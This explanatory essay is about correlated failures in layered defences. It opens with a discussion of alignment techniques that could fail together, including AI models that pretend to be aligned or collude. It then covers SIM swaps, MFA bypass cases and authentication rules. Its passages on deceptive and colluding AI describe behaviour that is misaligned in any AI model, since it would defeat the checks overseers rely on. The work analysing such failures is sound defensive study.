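Dung and Mai ask which AI alignment techniques would fail together, where alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. They compare seven techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it on another model's ratings, and having two models debate in front of a human judge. For each technique, they consider seven failure modes, or conditions that give it a non-negligible chance of failing. These include sudden jumps in AI capabilities, models that pretend to be aligned, and models that collude with one another.

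The resulting table resembles a fail-prone system, because each failure mode corresponds to a set of techniques that might fail together. Three techniques that take few resources to use with current models share five of the seven failure modes. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its training in a dangerous way. Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, share only this last failure mode. Dung and Mai therefore see combining them as promising, if the two turn out to be compatible.

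These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable. For example, one technique has a human split a difficult task into parts for weaker AIs. Dung and Mai warn in their text that the AIs working on the parts may deceive people or collude, but they mark the technique in their table as safe from both problems. The table also omits how likely each failure mode is, so two techniques that share one likely failure mode could be a worse pair than two that share three unlikely ones.

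A more basic objection is that correlations don't matter if the adversary is intelligent, because it can make normally unrelated failures happen together. If so, methods from nuclear safety may be a poor guide to powerful AI, since a reactor doesn't try to defeat its safeguards.

The objection is right about correlations in ordinary use. A supplier would very rarely lose control of its mailbox and its phone line on the same day by chance, but a fraudster can deliberately take over both. Similarly, Dung and Mai's figure of one joint failure in ten billion holds only if nothing is trying to make the techniques fail.

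It doesn't follow that shared failure modes are irrelevant. To defeat a check that relies on the mailbox and another that relies on the phone line, the fraudster has to take over both. If both checks relied on the mailbox, one break-in would be enough. A list of what the checks share shows how many separate things an adversary has to do, and this matters even if the adversary chooses when to do them. Dung and Mai's table therefore holds up better than their arithmetic. (Two of their failure modes, deception and collusion, already involve AI systems that act strategically.)

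The objection is stronger for a very capable adversary, because having to take several additional steps isn't much of an obstacle if each one is easy.

### What more layers can and can't do

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives several reasons for having many layers. Different threats may need different defences, a single layer that seems secure may have an undiscovered flaw, and putting more resources into one layer usually brings smaller and smaller gains. A layer that can't stop an attacker may still delay the attack, make it take more resources, or alert the defenders.

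How much redundancy increases an attacker's effort depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites. The service can continue as long as one of them works. Physically attacking all 13 sites takes almost 13 times as much effort as attacking one, and guessing a different strong password for each server takes 13 times as much. But if all the servers have the same software flaw, attacking 13 is hardly more difficult than attacking one. And if damage to one server can corrupt the whole system, having 13 gives the attacker more places to start.

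Catching a fraudster can be worth more than slowing one down. Suppose a fraudster can keep sending new hard cases, each with a 41% chance of getting past one check or a 17% chance of getting past two. If nobody investigates refused requests, the fraudster will eventually succeed, and the second check only raises the average number of attempts needed from about 2.4 to 5.9. If each refusal instead gives the company a 50% chance of identifying and stopping the fraudster, the chance of eventual success falls to 58% against one check and 29% against two. These figures assume the fraudster has to test the checks on the company's own systems. A fraudster who can practise on a copy of the second model can fail there without the company finding out.

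Waiting can help an attacker too. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker will strike when the chance of success is highest, so the average chance over all days is misleading. A fraudster might wait until the usual manager is on holiday.

Some layers add nothing against a particular adversary. For example, an agent's record of its reasoning can help a manager notice an honest mistake, but it doesn't protect against an adversary who controls the agent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) rates such records as strong evidence against error and no evidence against an adversary who controls the component that produces them.

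Layers may also be too weak to matter. OscarD argues that no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would stop government hackers who know of unpatched flaws, and that one highly secure layer would be better. A commenter on the post, zeshen, replies that safety engineers add barriers because even a strong one can fail, and that they don't see defence in depth as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD answers that limited budgets make that choice necessary.

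Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on the adversary. For the payment company, calling the supplier is probably the strongest layer, but it can also fail, so a second check that doesn't rely on the phone is still useful.

More layers can even make things worse. OscarD notes that they add complexity, which makes mistakes harder to spot and gives attackers more to exploit. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that adding guards at nuclear sites may reduce security. They can introduce a common cause of failure, each guard may leave the work to the others, and the organisation may feel safe enough to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simplified security system and found support for two of these three mechanisms, although a simulation can't show how often they occur at real sites. Similarly, a manager approving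 payments may read the summary less carefully if they know that an AI model has already judged the e-mail genuine.

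## SIM swaps: two channels that rest on one phone number

Calling the supplier makes the payment in the example safer because a fraudster then has to control the supplier's phone line as well as its mailbox. A SIM swap can remove this protection, because a fraudster who takes over a phone number sometimes gets the mailbox with it.

A mobile carrier keeps a record of which SIM card each phone number belongs to, and it sends calls and texts to that card. Customers often have good reasons to change the record, such as a lost phone. In a SIM swap, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*, a criminal deceives the carrier into reassigning the victim's number to a SIM card the criminal controls. The victim's phone loses service, and the criminal receives the victim's calls and texts.

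### Why one swap can defeat two factors

Many websites ask for a password and then text a code to the user's phone, so a thief should need both the password and the code. But some of them also let users reset a forgotten password with a text to the same number. Anyone who receives the texts can then get past both factors without knowing the old password.

Suppose a fraudster has a 5% chance of learning the password and, independently, a 5% chance of taking over the number. Because the number can be used to reset the password, taking over the number is enough to defeat both factors. They therefore fail together 5% of the time, rather than the 0.25% that the website's designers might expect.

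It is also slightly misleading to count the phone as the "something the user has" in MFA. The website never examines the phone. It finds out only who receives texts sent to the number, and the carrier's record determines that. The carrier's customer service desk is therefore part of the login system of every website that relies on the number, whether or not the carrier wants the job. (NIST classifies codes sent by text or phone call as a "restricted" method, meaning one with known risks.)

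### Fifty test accounts

Lee, Kaiser and colleagues tested how well US carriers protected the record in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020). In 2019 the Princeton University team opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five carriers. Research assistants then phoned customer service and asked them to move each number to a new SIM card. The assistants simulated a fairly weak fraudster who started with only the victim's name and phone number.

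| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 |
|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 |
| T-Mobile | 10 |
| Verizon | 10 |
| Tracfone | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 |

Each carrier had several ways to check a caller's identity, but a caller generally had to pass only one, even after failing several others in the same call. In nine of the 39 successful calls, all at Tracfone and US Mobile, the caller passed no check and the representative moved the number anyway. Lee and colleagues concluded that the carriers' software did not require a successful check before allowing the change.

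Ten calls per carrier is a small sample. A carrier that granted only three-quarters of such requests would still grant ten in a row about 6% of the time. The main results also cover only prepaid accounts, which made up 21% of US mobile connections in 2019. The team tried three accounts with monthly billing, each at a different carrier, and found hints of stronger checks, but three accounts are too few to establish much.

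Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, overstated the study's finding. In remarks that Lee and colleagues quote on the study's website, she said it had found that four out of five SIM-swap attempts in the United States succeed. The study's 78% is the success rate of test calls spread evenly over five carriers, and nobody knows the rate for real attempts. That rate could be higher, and Lee and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because many real fraudsters know more about their victims and are more persuasive.

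### What the phone number opened

The team also examined 145 websites that offered codes by text or phone call. At 83 of them, a fraudster who controlled the phone number and knew the password could defeat the recommended or compulsory settings. At 17, users could choose settings that let a fraudster get in with the number alone, because it received both the login code and the password reset. Thirteen of those 17 recommended such settings or made them the default.

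Users could not always tell that they depended on their phone number. Ten websites recommended a more secure method but also suggested a weak one as a backup. Seven enrolled users in text codes without telling them, and users who then chose another method stayed enrolled. Those users might reasonably believe that a SIM swap was no longer a threat.

Lee and colleagues told the carriers about their findings in July 2019. The following January, T-Mobile reported that it had stopped using one of the checks the study had found insecure. The team also notified the 17 companies whose websites were vulnerable to a SIM swap alone. Lee and colleagues report that nine had not fixed the problem when the study came out, and they blame this partly on poor processes for receiving such reports.

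A carrier's checks may be adequate for protecting a phone plan, and a password reset by text is convenient for a website's users. The danger comes from combining the two. No single company designed that combination, which helps explain why the problem persisted. Lee and colleagues hold the carriers ultimately responsible, but they also recommend that websites stop making text codes the default.

### Account access graphs

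Account access graphs, which Sven Hammann and colleagues introduced in 2019, are a way to find such combinations. The graph shows a person's accounts, devices and passwords as points, with arrows from each one to whatever it helps to open. Arrows of the same colour are all needed together, and each colour is an alternative route. The graph of "and" and "or" routes in the first section is a version of this.

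Take a customer with a phone number, an e-mail account and a bank account:

- **The e-mail account** opens with its password and a texted code. If the customer forgets the password, a texted code is enough.
- **The bank account** opens with a different password and a texted code. If the customer forgets that password, the bank requires a link sent to the e-mail account and a texted code.

Write N for control of the phone number, P for the e-mail password and Q for the bank password. The e-mail account (E) and the bank account (B) then open as follows:

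E = (P and N) or N = N

B = (Q and N) or (E and N) = (Q and N) or N = N

The two passwords make no difference, because someone who controls the phone number can always take the route that doesn't need them. The bank account has one minimal cut set, which contains only the phone number. The bank might think its recovery route is strong because it uses two channels, and its own settings wouldn't show the weakness, which is in the customer's e-mail account.

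The graph also helps compare repairs. Suppose the bank replaces texted login codes with an authenticator app, which generates codes on the phone without using the phone number, but keeps its recovery route unchanged. Or suppose the e-mail provider stops accepting a text for recovery and instead asks for a code that the customer has printed and stored.

| Setup | Minimal cut sets for the bank account |
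|---|---|
| Original | {number} |
| Bank uses an app for login, with the old recovery route | {number}, {bank password, app} |
| E-mail recovery uses a printed code | {number, bank password}, {number, e-mail password}, {number, printed code} |

The change to the e-mail account protects the bank account against a SIM swap, because an attacker then needs something else in addition to the phone number. The bank's new app doesn't help against this attack.

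Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, call a recovery route a backdoor if it lets a particular kind of attacker into an account that they could not enter through the normal login alone. Whether an account has a backdoor therefore depends on the attacker. In the original setup, both accounts have a backdoor for an attacker who can receive the customer's texts but knows no passwords. Without access to the texts, an attacker can't get into either account, even with both passwords.

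A backdoor can also be several accounts away, which makes it hard to assess one account in isolation. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* could not examine every e-mail account that people used for recovery, so it cautiously gave all of them a low security score.

Hammann and colleagues drew the graphs of 20 people aged 19 to 40. Eighteen relied on text messages for at least one account. Fifteen could recover an account by text, twelve used texts as a second factor, and nine did both, though not necessarily for the same account. A phone was the most important point in eight of the graphs, measured by its share of the possible ways into the person's accounts. Participants often underestimated how much depended on their most important accounts and devices. The group was small and young, so the proportions may not hold for everyone.

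Removing recovery routes can lock owners out of their accounts. One participant who had moved abroad and lost an old phone number could not get into either of two e-mail accounts for 30 days. Radomirović (2025), in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, notes that missing connections between accounts have led people to lose cryptocurrency wallets. An intruder can also lock out the owner by resetting the password. Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, in *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, extended the method to cover such changes, in which users or attackers add and remove ways to access an account.

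The same reasoning applies to the call to the supplier. Suppose the supplier is a small business whose owner can reset the mailbox password by text, and the company calls that same mobile number. A fraudster who takes over the number gets the mailbox too. The company can't see the supplier's recovery settings, so it would not know that both channels depend on one number. The company would do better to call a number that isn't used to recover the mailbox.

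### The SEC's X account

On 9 January 2024, someone took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. At 4:11 pm, a post on the account falsely announced that the SEC had approved funds that hold bitcoin, a decision investors were awaiting. According to the Department of Justice, the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction.

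The SEC (2024) reported that the intruder had obtained control of the phone number associated with the X account through the SEC's carrier, and had then reset the account's password. The SEC found no evidence that the intruder had entered any of its systems. In 2025 a court sentenced an Alabama man to 14 months in prison for his part in the takeover, which included carrying out the SIM swap.

The account had no second factor when the swap happened. X had turned off MFA in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble getting in, and it stayed off until after the attack. The case shows that a recovery route through a phone number can be enough to take over an account that has no second factor.

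Leaving MFA on might not have helped, because any codes texted to the same number would have gone to the intruder. An authenticator app would have been a separate obstacle, unless the intruder could use the phone number to bypass it. The SEC does not say which method it had used.

Two other channels still worked. SEC staff posted a warning from the chair's X account 15 minutes after the false announcement. The SEC also publishes its decisions on its website before it mentions them on social media, so anyone who checked there would have found no approval, but some traders evidently acted without checking.

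### Losses, rules and arrests

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest official US figures for SIM swaps.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million |

Losses fell by 64% in two years, but complaints fell by only about 10%. A few large thefts can greatly affect the totals. SlashGear's *There's A Reason T-Mobile Didn't Want Customers To See This Court Document* describes a customer who lost about $37 million in cryptocurrency to a SIM swap, more than twice the total losses reported in complaints for 2025. An arbitration award later required T-Mobile to pay $33 million.

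The figures probably understate the problem. Many victims never complain to the FBI, and each complaint has only one crime type, so a complaint about savings stolen after a SIM swap may count as another kind of fraud. Even so, SIM swaps are now a small part of reported cybercrime. The FBI attributes about $360 million of losses in 2025 to criminals who took over accounts by pretending to work for the victim's bank or another financial institution, roughly 20 times the reported losses from SIM swaps.

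The FCC adopted rules in November 2023 that require carriers to use more secure methods to check customers' identities. According to Lee and colleagues, the rules cite their study more than 50 times. The FCC has also acted against individual carriers. Dempsey's *The FCC issues cybersecurity model for the mobile telecommunications industry* describes a settlement that committed T-Mobile to a long list of security practices after four incidents between 2021 and 2023.

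Better identity checks don't address every way of taking over a number. SC Media's *4 arrested in Poland for SIM-swapping and cryptocurrency theft* (2026) reports that Polish police, working with US agencies, arrested four people in June 2026. Investigators suspect the group of breaking into companies that work with phone carriers, hijacking e-mail accounts, and using that access to take over victims' numbers and then their cryptocurrency accounts. Investigators estimate that the group stole millions of dollars. If the allegations are true, the carriers' business partners were a shared dependency too, and asking callers stricter questions might not have helped.

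### Repairing a shared dependency

T-Mobile said in November 2026 that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022. The company credits tighter identity checks, biometric verification and settings that protect a number from being moved (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). By contrast, when Lee and colleagues asked five carriers in 2019 for extra protection on prepaid accounts, none had any to offer.

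Complaints to the FBI have fallen much less, but the two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. T-Mobile's figure covers one carrier and starts a year earlier. Most of T-Mobile's improvement may have come before 2023, or fraudsters may have moved to other carriers' customers.

If the fall is as large as T-Mobile reports, it shows an advantage of repairing a shared dependency at its source. Every account that relies on a T-Mobile number became safer without any action by the websites, including any that had ignored the Princeton team's warnings. Fixing the problem at the websites instead would require each one to change its recovery rules.

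But someone who takes over the phone number can still get into everything it gave access to before. In the bank example, suppose a fraudster's chance of taking over the number falls from 5% to 0.05%. The chance of getting into the bank account falls by the same factor of 100, but the two passwords still add no protection.

The improvement is also smaller if attackers have other ways to take over the number. Suppose SIM swaps account for 4.5 percentage points of the original 5%, and other methods for the remaining 0.5. Cutting successful swaps by 99% leaves a total risk of about 0.55%, so the account is only about nine times safer. This resembles the floor in the beta-factor model, where adding checks of the same kind can't remove a common cause.

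There are several other ways to get access to the number or its messages. Carriers reassign old numbers to new customers, who may then receive texts meant for the previous owner. EPIC (2024), a US privacy organisation, cites research on weaknesses in the phone networks themselves, which no check on a customer's identity can fix. T-Mobile has also described an attempted intrusion by a group it believes is government-sponsored. According to TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026), the hackers came in through another provider's connection, and T-Mobile says it stopped them before they reached customers' calls and texts.

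Attackers also adapt to security fixes. TeleSemana reports that attacks on T-Mobile using login credentials fell by 35% over a recent 12-month period, while attempted intrusions of all kinds rose by 37%. T-Mobile interprets this as attackers changing their tactics. Customers also want convenience, and in 2025 the company restored their ability to move their own numbers to new SIM cards through its app, which it had removed in 2022 because of security concerns.

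A website can protect its users against all of these routes by not letting the same phone number both reset the password and receive the login code. A thief who stole the number would then still need the password.

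## MFA bypass: separate factors that meet in one person or session

Even if a website stops using one phone number for both password resets and login codes, the user still knows the password and sees the code, so anyone who deceives the user may get both without involving the phone company. Technically separate factors can also meet in a login session, in a cloud account that stores copies of the codes, or at a help desk that can replace all the factors.

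### One user gives away both factors

A fake website can imitate a company's login page. A user who mistakes it for the real one enters the password and then the code, because the real website also asks for both. The fraudster passes them on to the real website and is logged in as the user.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US guideline SP 800-63B-4 of July 2025, explains that the code doesn't prevent this because nothing connects a code typed by hand to the website where the user enters it. NIST also requires users to carry a code from one channel to the other, which ties the approval to one login session, but that session may be the fraudster's. Because the code works only once and expires within minutes, a thief can't save it for later but can still use it immediately.

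The two factors tend to fail together, because someone who has just entered a password has already accepted the page as genuine and has little reason to hesitate over the code.

A company also has many users, and a fraudster usually needs to fool only one. If each of 20 employees independently has a 5% chance of believing a false page, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If training halved each employee's chance, the chance of at least one being fooled would still be about 40%.

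### Repeated prompts

Some services send a prompt to the user's phone instead of a code, and the user taps to approve. If the service asks for the password first, an unexpected prompt probably means that someone else has entered the password correctly and that the user's approval is the only check left.

In what NIST calls an "authentication fatigue" attack, the attacker keeps triggering prompts until the user approves one. Suppose a user approves 2% of unexpected prompts. A single prompt is then a fairly good check, but after 100 prompts the chance that the user has approved at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the service stops after ten prompts, the chance is about 18%. NIST recommends such a limit but leaves the number to the provider.

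Under NIST's rule about carrying a code between channels, a careless tap is not enough to approve a login. Choosing the right number from a short list doesn't satisfy the rule, because the user might guess it. With a list of three, a user who has a 2% chance of tapping at random on each of the 100 prompts would let the attacker in about 49% of the time.

Requiring users to transfer a code helps protect those who are annoyed or not paying attention, but it does much less for users who believe the login is genuine, because they will transfer the code willingly.

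### Codes copied to a cloud account

Retool, which makes a platform for building business software, published an account of an attack of 27 August 2023 in which several layers failed together. Employees had to get through a private network connection, a central login service called Okta and a final MFA check to reach Retool's support tool. Retool used one-time codes at each of these layers, and also for its Google accounts.

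The attacker sent text messages to several employees. Almost all ignored them, but one logged in on a fake website and then gave another code to a caller who claimed to work in IT. That code let the attacker register another device on the employee's Okta account. From then on, the attacker could approve Okta logins without the employee.

Control of the Okta account also gave access to the employee's Google account. The employee's Google Authenticator app had saved copies of its codes there, so the attacker also had the codes for the other layers. For this employee, the Okta account had become a minimal cut set with one member, although Retool's administrators thought they had several separate checks.

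Retool puts much of the blame on Google for steering users towards saving codes in the cloud and giving companies no central way to turn the feature off. That seems fair, but Retool's own setup also mattered. One extra code was enough to register a new device, and the same kind of code protected every layer. Without the cloud copies, the attacker would have had to keep asking the employee for codes. The employee was already growing suspicious during the call, so the attack might well have ended there.

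According to Retool, the caller used an AI-generated imitation (a deepfake) of a real colleague's voice, and knew the office floor plan and the company's internal procedures. Retool doesn't explain how it established that the voice was a deepfake. The attack may not have depended on the deepfake, because the employee had entered login details on the false website before the call.

### A support desk that can replace every factor

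The attacker took over the accounts of 27 Retool customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry, without deceiving any of them. Retool's support tool could change a customer's e-mail address and reset the password. The customers were separate companies with separate staff, but they all depended on that tool.

Retool reversed the changes and gives no figure for losses. CNCF's *Spear Phishing Attack Targets Customers of Retool Development Platform*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, mentions reports that the attacker used a portal built with Retool to control the money of one customer's users.

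Any help desk that can replace both a forgotten password and a lost phone creates the same dependency. The account has two minimal cut sets,

{password, phone} and {help desk},

and a fraudster who convinces the help desk needs neither factor. Requiring two employees to approve a reset would help only if the second checked the caller's identity separately. If the second employee relied on the first one's notes, the fraudster would still have to deceive only one person.

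NIST treats changing the phone number that receives login codes as registering a new authentication factor, and requires the same safeguards. Without them, an attacker could easily redirect the codes to their own phone, which is as useful as stealing them.

Retool customers who ran the software on their own computers were not affected because their copies loaded nothing from Retool's cloud. Retool also found that some customers whose accounts were stolen had built enough protection into their own applications to repel the attacker. In both cases, Retool's support tool could not change what protected the customer.

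### A meeting of fabricated colleagues

People can also act as verification channels, and several people can seem like several channels, as they did in a fraud against Arup, a British engineering and design company.

In mid-January 2024, according to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first, but put this aside after a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other staff. Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts.

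Construction Management reports that the colleagues on the call were fakes, which the police said were made from past video conferences. The employee discovered the fraud only after speaking to head office. The money was gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The employee seemed to have a written request, the chief financial officer's face and voice, and several other colleagues on the call. But the message that made the request had also invited the employee to the call, so the same fraudsters controlled all of this evidence.

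Suppose a fraudster has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a convincing imitation of a colleague. If three imitations succeeded or failed independently, all three would be convincing 1 time in 8,000. But a fraudster who has the software and recordings to imitate one colleague can probably imitate the others too, so the real chance is much closer to 1 in 20. The extra people made the call more persuasive without adding much evidence. According to HRD's *Firm targeted by HK$200-million deepfake incident in Hong Kong revealed*, Hong Kong police similarly advised people to be vigilant even in meetings with many participants.

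The employee made all 15 transfers because of the same false belief, so making 15 of them didn't give the employee 15 separate chances to catch the fraud either. The fraudsters didn't control the conversation with head office, though, so it would probably have prevented the loss if it had happened before the first transfer.

CNN reporter Magramo quotes Arup as confirming that the fraud involved fake voices and images, and as saying that its internal systems were not compromised. If so, better passwords or login codes would have made no difference, because a real employee was using a real account.

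The same problem would arise in the payment example if the company confirmed the supplier's new bank details on a video call that it joined through a link in the supplier's e-mail. The call would depend on the same mailbox as the e-mail, no matter how many of the supplier's staff appeared on it.

Genuine accounts can mislead people too. In late 2026, Portuguese police warned that takeovers of WhatsApp accounts had nearly tripled since September, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Fraudsters use these accounts to ask the owners' relatives for money, and a relative who checks the sender's name and number will find both correct.

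### What European rules mean by independence

Article 9 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payment firms to keep the elements of a customer's proof of identity independent "in terms of technology, algorithms and parameters". This clearly applies when a compromised phone exposes both a password and a code, but less clearly when a customer gives both to a fraudster, because all the technology may have worked as intended.

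Another article deals with part of that problem through "dynamic linking", a form of binding. The customer must see the amount and payee of an online payment, and the authentication code must be valid only for that amount and payee. A fraudster who obtains the code therefore can't use it for a payment with a different amount or payee.

Dynamic linking doesn't help if the fraudster persuades the customer to approve the fraudulent payment itself. The Arup employee presumably knew the amounts and the account numbers, and was wrong only about who had asked for the transfers.

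The regulation also lets a bank skip strong authentication for payees on a customer's trusted list. The customer must authenticate to add someone to the list, but later payments to that payee may need no further check. If a fraudster tricks the customer into adding a payee, every later payment to that payee can depend on that one mistake.

The rules also require elements from different categories, such as a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority, which drafts the technical standards, was asked whether two independent elements from the same category would be enough. Its 2018 opinion had already said that the categories must differ.

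Requiring factors from different categories makes compliance easier to check, but it doesn't ensure that the factors are independent. A password and a code app belong to different categories, yet one phone may hold both. Two security keys kept in separate buildings are more independent, even though they belong to the same category, because a thief would have to steal both.

The EU's planned replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, keeps both requirements but adds an exception. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a payment firm could use two elements from the "something the customer is" category, which includes behaviour as well as physical features. The firm would have to show its national regulator that the two remain fully independent and that security stays high. The European Banking Authority would have 18 months from the regulation's entry into force to write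 guidelines on how to assess this.

A face and a fingerprint are different features of the body, but the same phone often reads both. If someone has tampered with the phone, neither result is reliable. NIST accepts a biometric check only in combination with a physical device, and it doesn't accept voice comparison at all.

The new regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to voting results cited in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief reports that the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before late 2028.

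The regulation also protects some customers who are deceived despite the checks. If a fraudster poses as a consumer's own bank, the bank would generally have to refund the payment, unless it had objective reasons to suspect the consumer of fraud or gross negligence. The rule wouldn't cover a fraudster who posed as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser.

Another provision would delay increases to a customer's spending limit by four hours, unless the customer has chosen otherwise. A customer's approval is a poor safeguard while a persuasive caller is on the phone, but the customer may reconsider a few hours later. A request to turn off the delay would also have to wait that long, so the caller could not avoid it by persuading the customer to turn it off.

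### What NIST requires of codes sent by phone

NIST still allows services to send codes by text message or phone call. A service that does so must offer at least one alternative that NIST does not restrict, explain the risks to users and plan for the possibility that NIST will stop accepting phone-based codes. Before sending a code, it should also consider warning signs such as a recent SIM change.

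These conditions mainly address the phone number as a shared dependency. No out-of-band method counts as phishing-resistant under the guideline, even if the second channel is completely secure, because a user can still give an impostor what arrives through it. NIST defines phishing resistance as a login method's ability to keep usable proofs of identity from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in.

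### Keys tied to the genuine website

Some login methods meet this definition by letting the user's device, rather than the user, check which website is asking. NIST's example is WebAuthn, a web standard used by many security keys. It works roughly as follows:

1. When the user registers, the device creates a pair of related keys for that website. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public key.
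2. At each login, the website sends a new random number.
3. The browser identifies the website's domain name, and the device selects the private key that belongs to that name.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the random number, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

A fake website has a different domain name, so the device finds no matching key, however convincing the page looks. The user can't read the private key out to a caller, because the user never sees it. An old signature can't be reused, because each login requires a signature on a new number.

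This separates the two factors again. Users fooled by a fake page may still give away their passwords, but what they believe doesn't affect which key the device selects.

The table compares common second factors against an attacker who already has the password. It assumes that the attacker can't use a recovery route to replace the factor.

| Second factor | False website | Repeated prompts | SIM swap |
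|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text | Vulnerable | Not applicable | Vulnerable |
| Code from an app | Vulnerable | Not applicable | Resistant |
| Prompt approved with a tap | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| Prompt that needs a code from the login page | Vulnerable | More resistant | Resistant |
| Key tied to the website | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant |

WebAuthn relies on the browser to identify the website correctly. Browsers do this with certificates, and an attacker who wrongly obtained a certificate for the real domain could undermine the check. NIST considers another method, channel binding, more secure. In channel binding, the device signs a value unique to the encrypted connection, so an impostor can't reuse the signature on a different connection even with such a certificate. US government employees' smart cards work this way. NIST accepts both methods as phishing-resistant.

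### What the keys don't cover

A key protects the login, but after that the website identifies the user by a session secret, which the browser sends with each request. Someone who steals that secret from an infected computer may be able to continue the session without the password or the key. European payment rules limit the risk by requiring online banking sessions to end after five minutes without activity, but this does little against an intruder who stays active.

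An attacker can also bypass the key through a fallback, such as a texted code that the account still accepts or a help desk that will register a new key for a convincing caller. NIST requires phishing resistance only at the highest of its three assurance levels. At the middle level, services must offer a phishing-resistant option, but users don't have to choose it.

Copying keys between devices creates another shared dependency. Many people now use passkeys, keys of this kind that a cloud account often copies across a user's devices. That account then becomes a possible way into every website that relies on those keys, much as the Google account did at Retool. NIST sets extra requirements for services that copy keys, and at its highest assurance level it accepts only keys that can't leave their hardware.

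There is a good argument for allowing copies elsewhere. A user who loses the phone holding their only key has to go through account recovery, which is often weaker than the login it replaces. A well-protected cloud copy may therefore be safer overall than a key that no one can copy but that a help desk will replace after a few questions.

The FIDO Alliance (2025), the industry group behind the WebAuthn-based FIDO2 specifications, told the European Commission that doubts about whether passkeys fully comply with the current payment rules were slowing their adoption by European financial firms. The group has an interest in wider adoption, but the doubts are understandable because the rules require measures to prevent copying of an authentication factor that is something the customer has, and synced passkeys are designed to be copied.

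A key also doesn't verify that the user has a good reason for a payment. The Arup employee could have logged in with the most secure key available and made the same 15 transfers. In the payment example, a key could confirm that the real manager had approved the request, and dynamic linking could tie the approval to the exact amount and account. But the manager would still be relying only on the agent's claim that the account belonged to the supplier.

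Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before they send a euro transfer. The Portugal Brief reports that the Bank of Portugal's service checked 404 million payments in its first year. In the payment example, this check would use the bank's records instead of the supplier's e-mail, so it could reveal that the new account belonged to someone else. It couldn't detect the fraud if the fraudster had also opened an account in the supplier's name.

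## What formal analyses of out-of-band protocols prove

Comparing login methods against one attack at a time can miss combined attacks, which formal analysis can cover. Researchers mathematically describe a protocol, the sequence of messages that people and devices exchange. They state what the attacker controls and which security property the protocol should have. Then they either prove that the property always holds or find a case that violates it.

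A proof about an out-of-band protocol holds only under its assumptions, and one of these is usually that the attacker can't alter what arrives over the second channel. The proof shows that the protocol works if that channel is trustworthy, but someone still has to establish that the real channel is trustworthy. If a fraudster takes over a phone number, a proof about codes texted to that number is still mathematically correct, but it no longer applies.

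Finding a protocol's assumptions can be a large part of formally analyzing it. In *A Formal Analysis of the FIDO UAF Protocol*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2021) studied a standard that lets people log in with, for example, a phone's fingerprint reader. They report that many of the standard's assumptions and goals are implicit in more than 500 pages of specifications across 19 documents.

### Short authenticated strings

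Suppose a supplier sends a long document with its new bank details, and the company receiving it wants to confirm by phone that nobody changed it on the way. Reading the whole document aloud would be slow. *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (Vaudenay, 2005) shows how the two sides can instead compare something as short as a five-digit number.

Vaudenay assumes that the attacker fully controls the ordinary channel. On the second channel, the attacker can't forge or change a string but can delay, delete or replay it. The second channel doesn't need to be secret, so a phone call, a voicemail or even a postcard can serve, as long as the recipient can recognise the sender's voice or handwriting.

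The obvious method is to read out a fingerprint of the document, which a computer calculates with a hash function. But an attacker could privately try altered documents until one of them had the same short fingerprint. To rule this out, the fingerprint has to be about 160 bits long, or 16 short English words. Vaudenay's protocol avoids the problem by adding random numbers that the attacker can't know in advance:

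1. The supplier's computer picks a random string of k bits. It sends the document with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope and fixes the string without revealing it.
2. The company's computer picks its own random string of k bits and sends it back.
3. The supplier's computer opens the commitment.
4. Each computer combines the two random strings into one string of k bits. The supplier reads out the result over the phone, and the company checks that it matches.

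An attacker who changes the document also has to replace the commitment, because the original one belongs to the original document. The attacker must therefore fix a string before learning the company's, so the final strings match only by luck. If they are k bits long, the probability is 1 in 2ᵏ, or 1 in 32,768 for 15 bits. Vaudenay proves that no practical attacker with a single attempt can do noticeably better if the commitment is secure. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (2025) still uses this model and gives 20 bits as an example, which makes the chance about 1 in a million.

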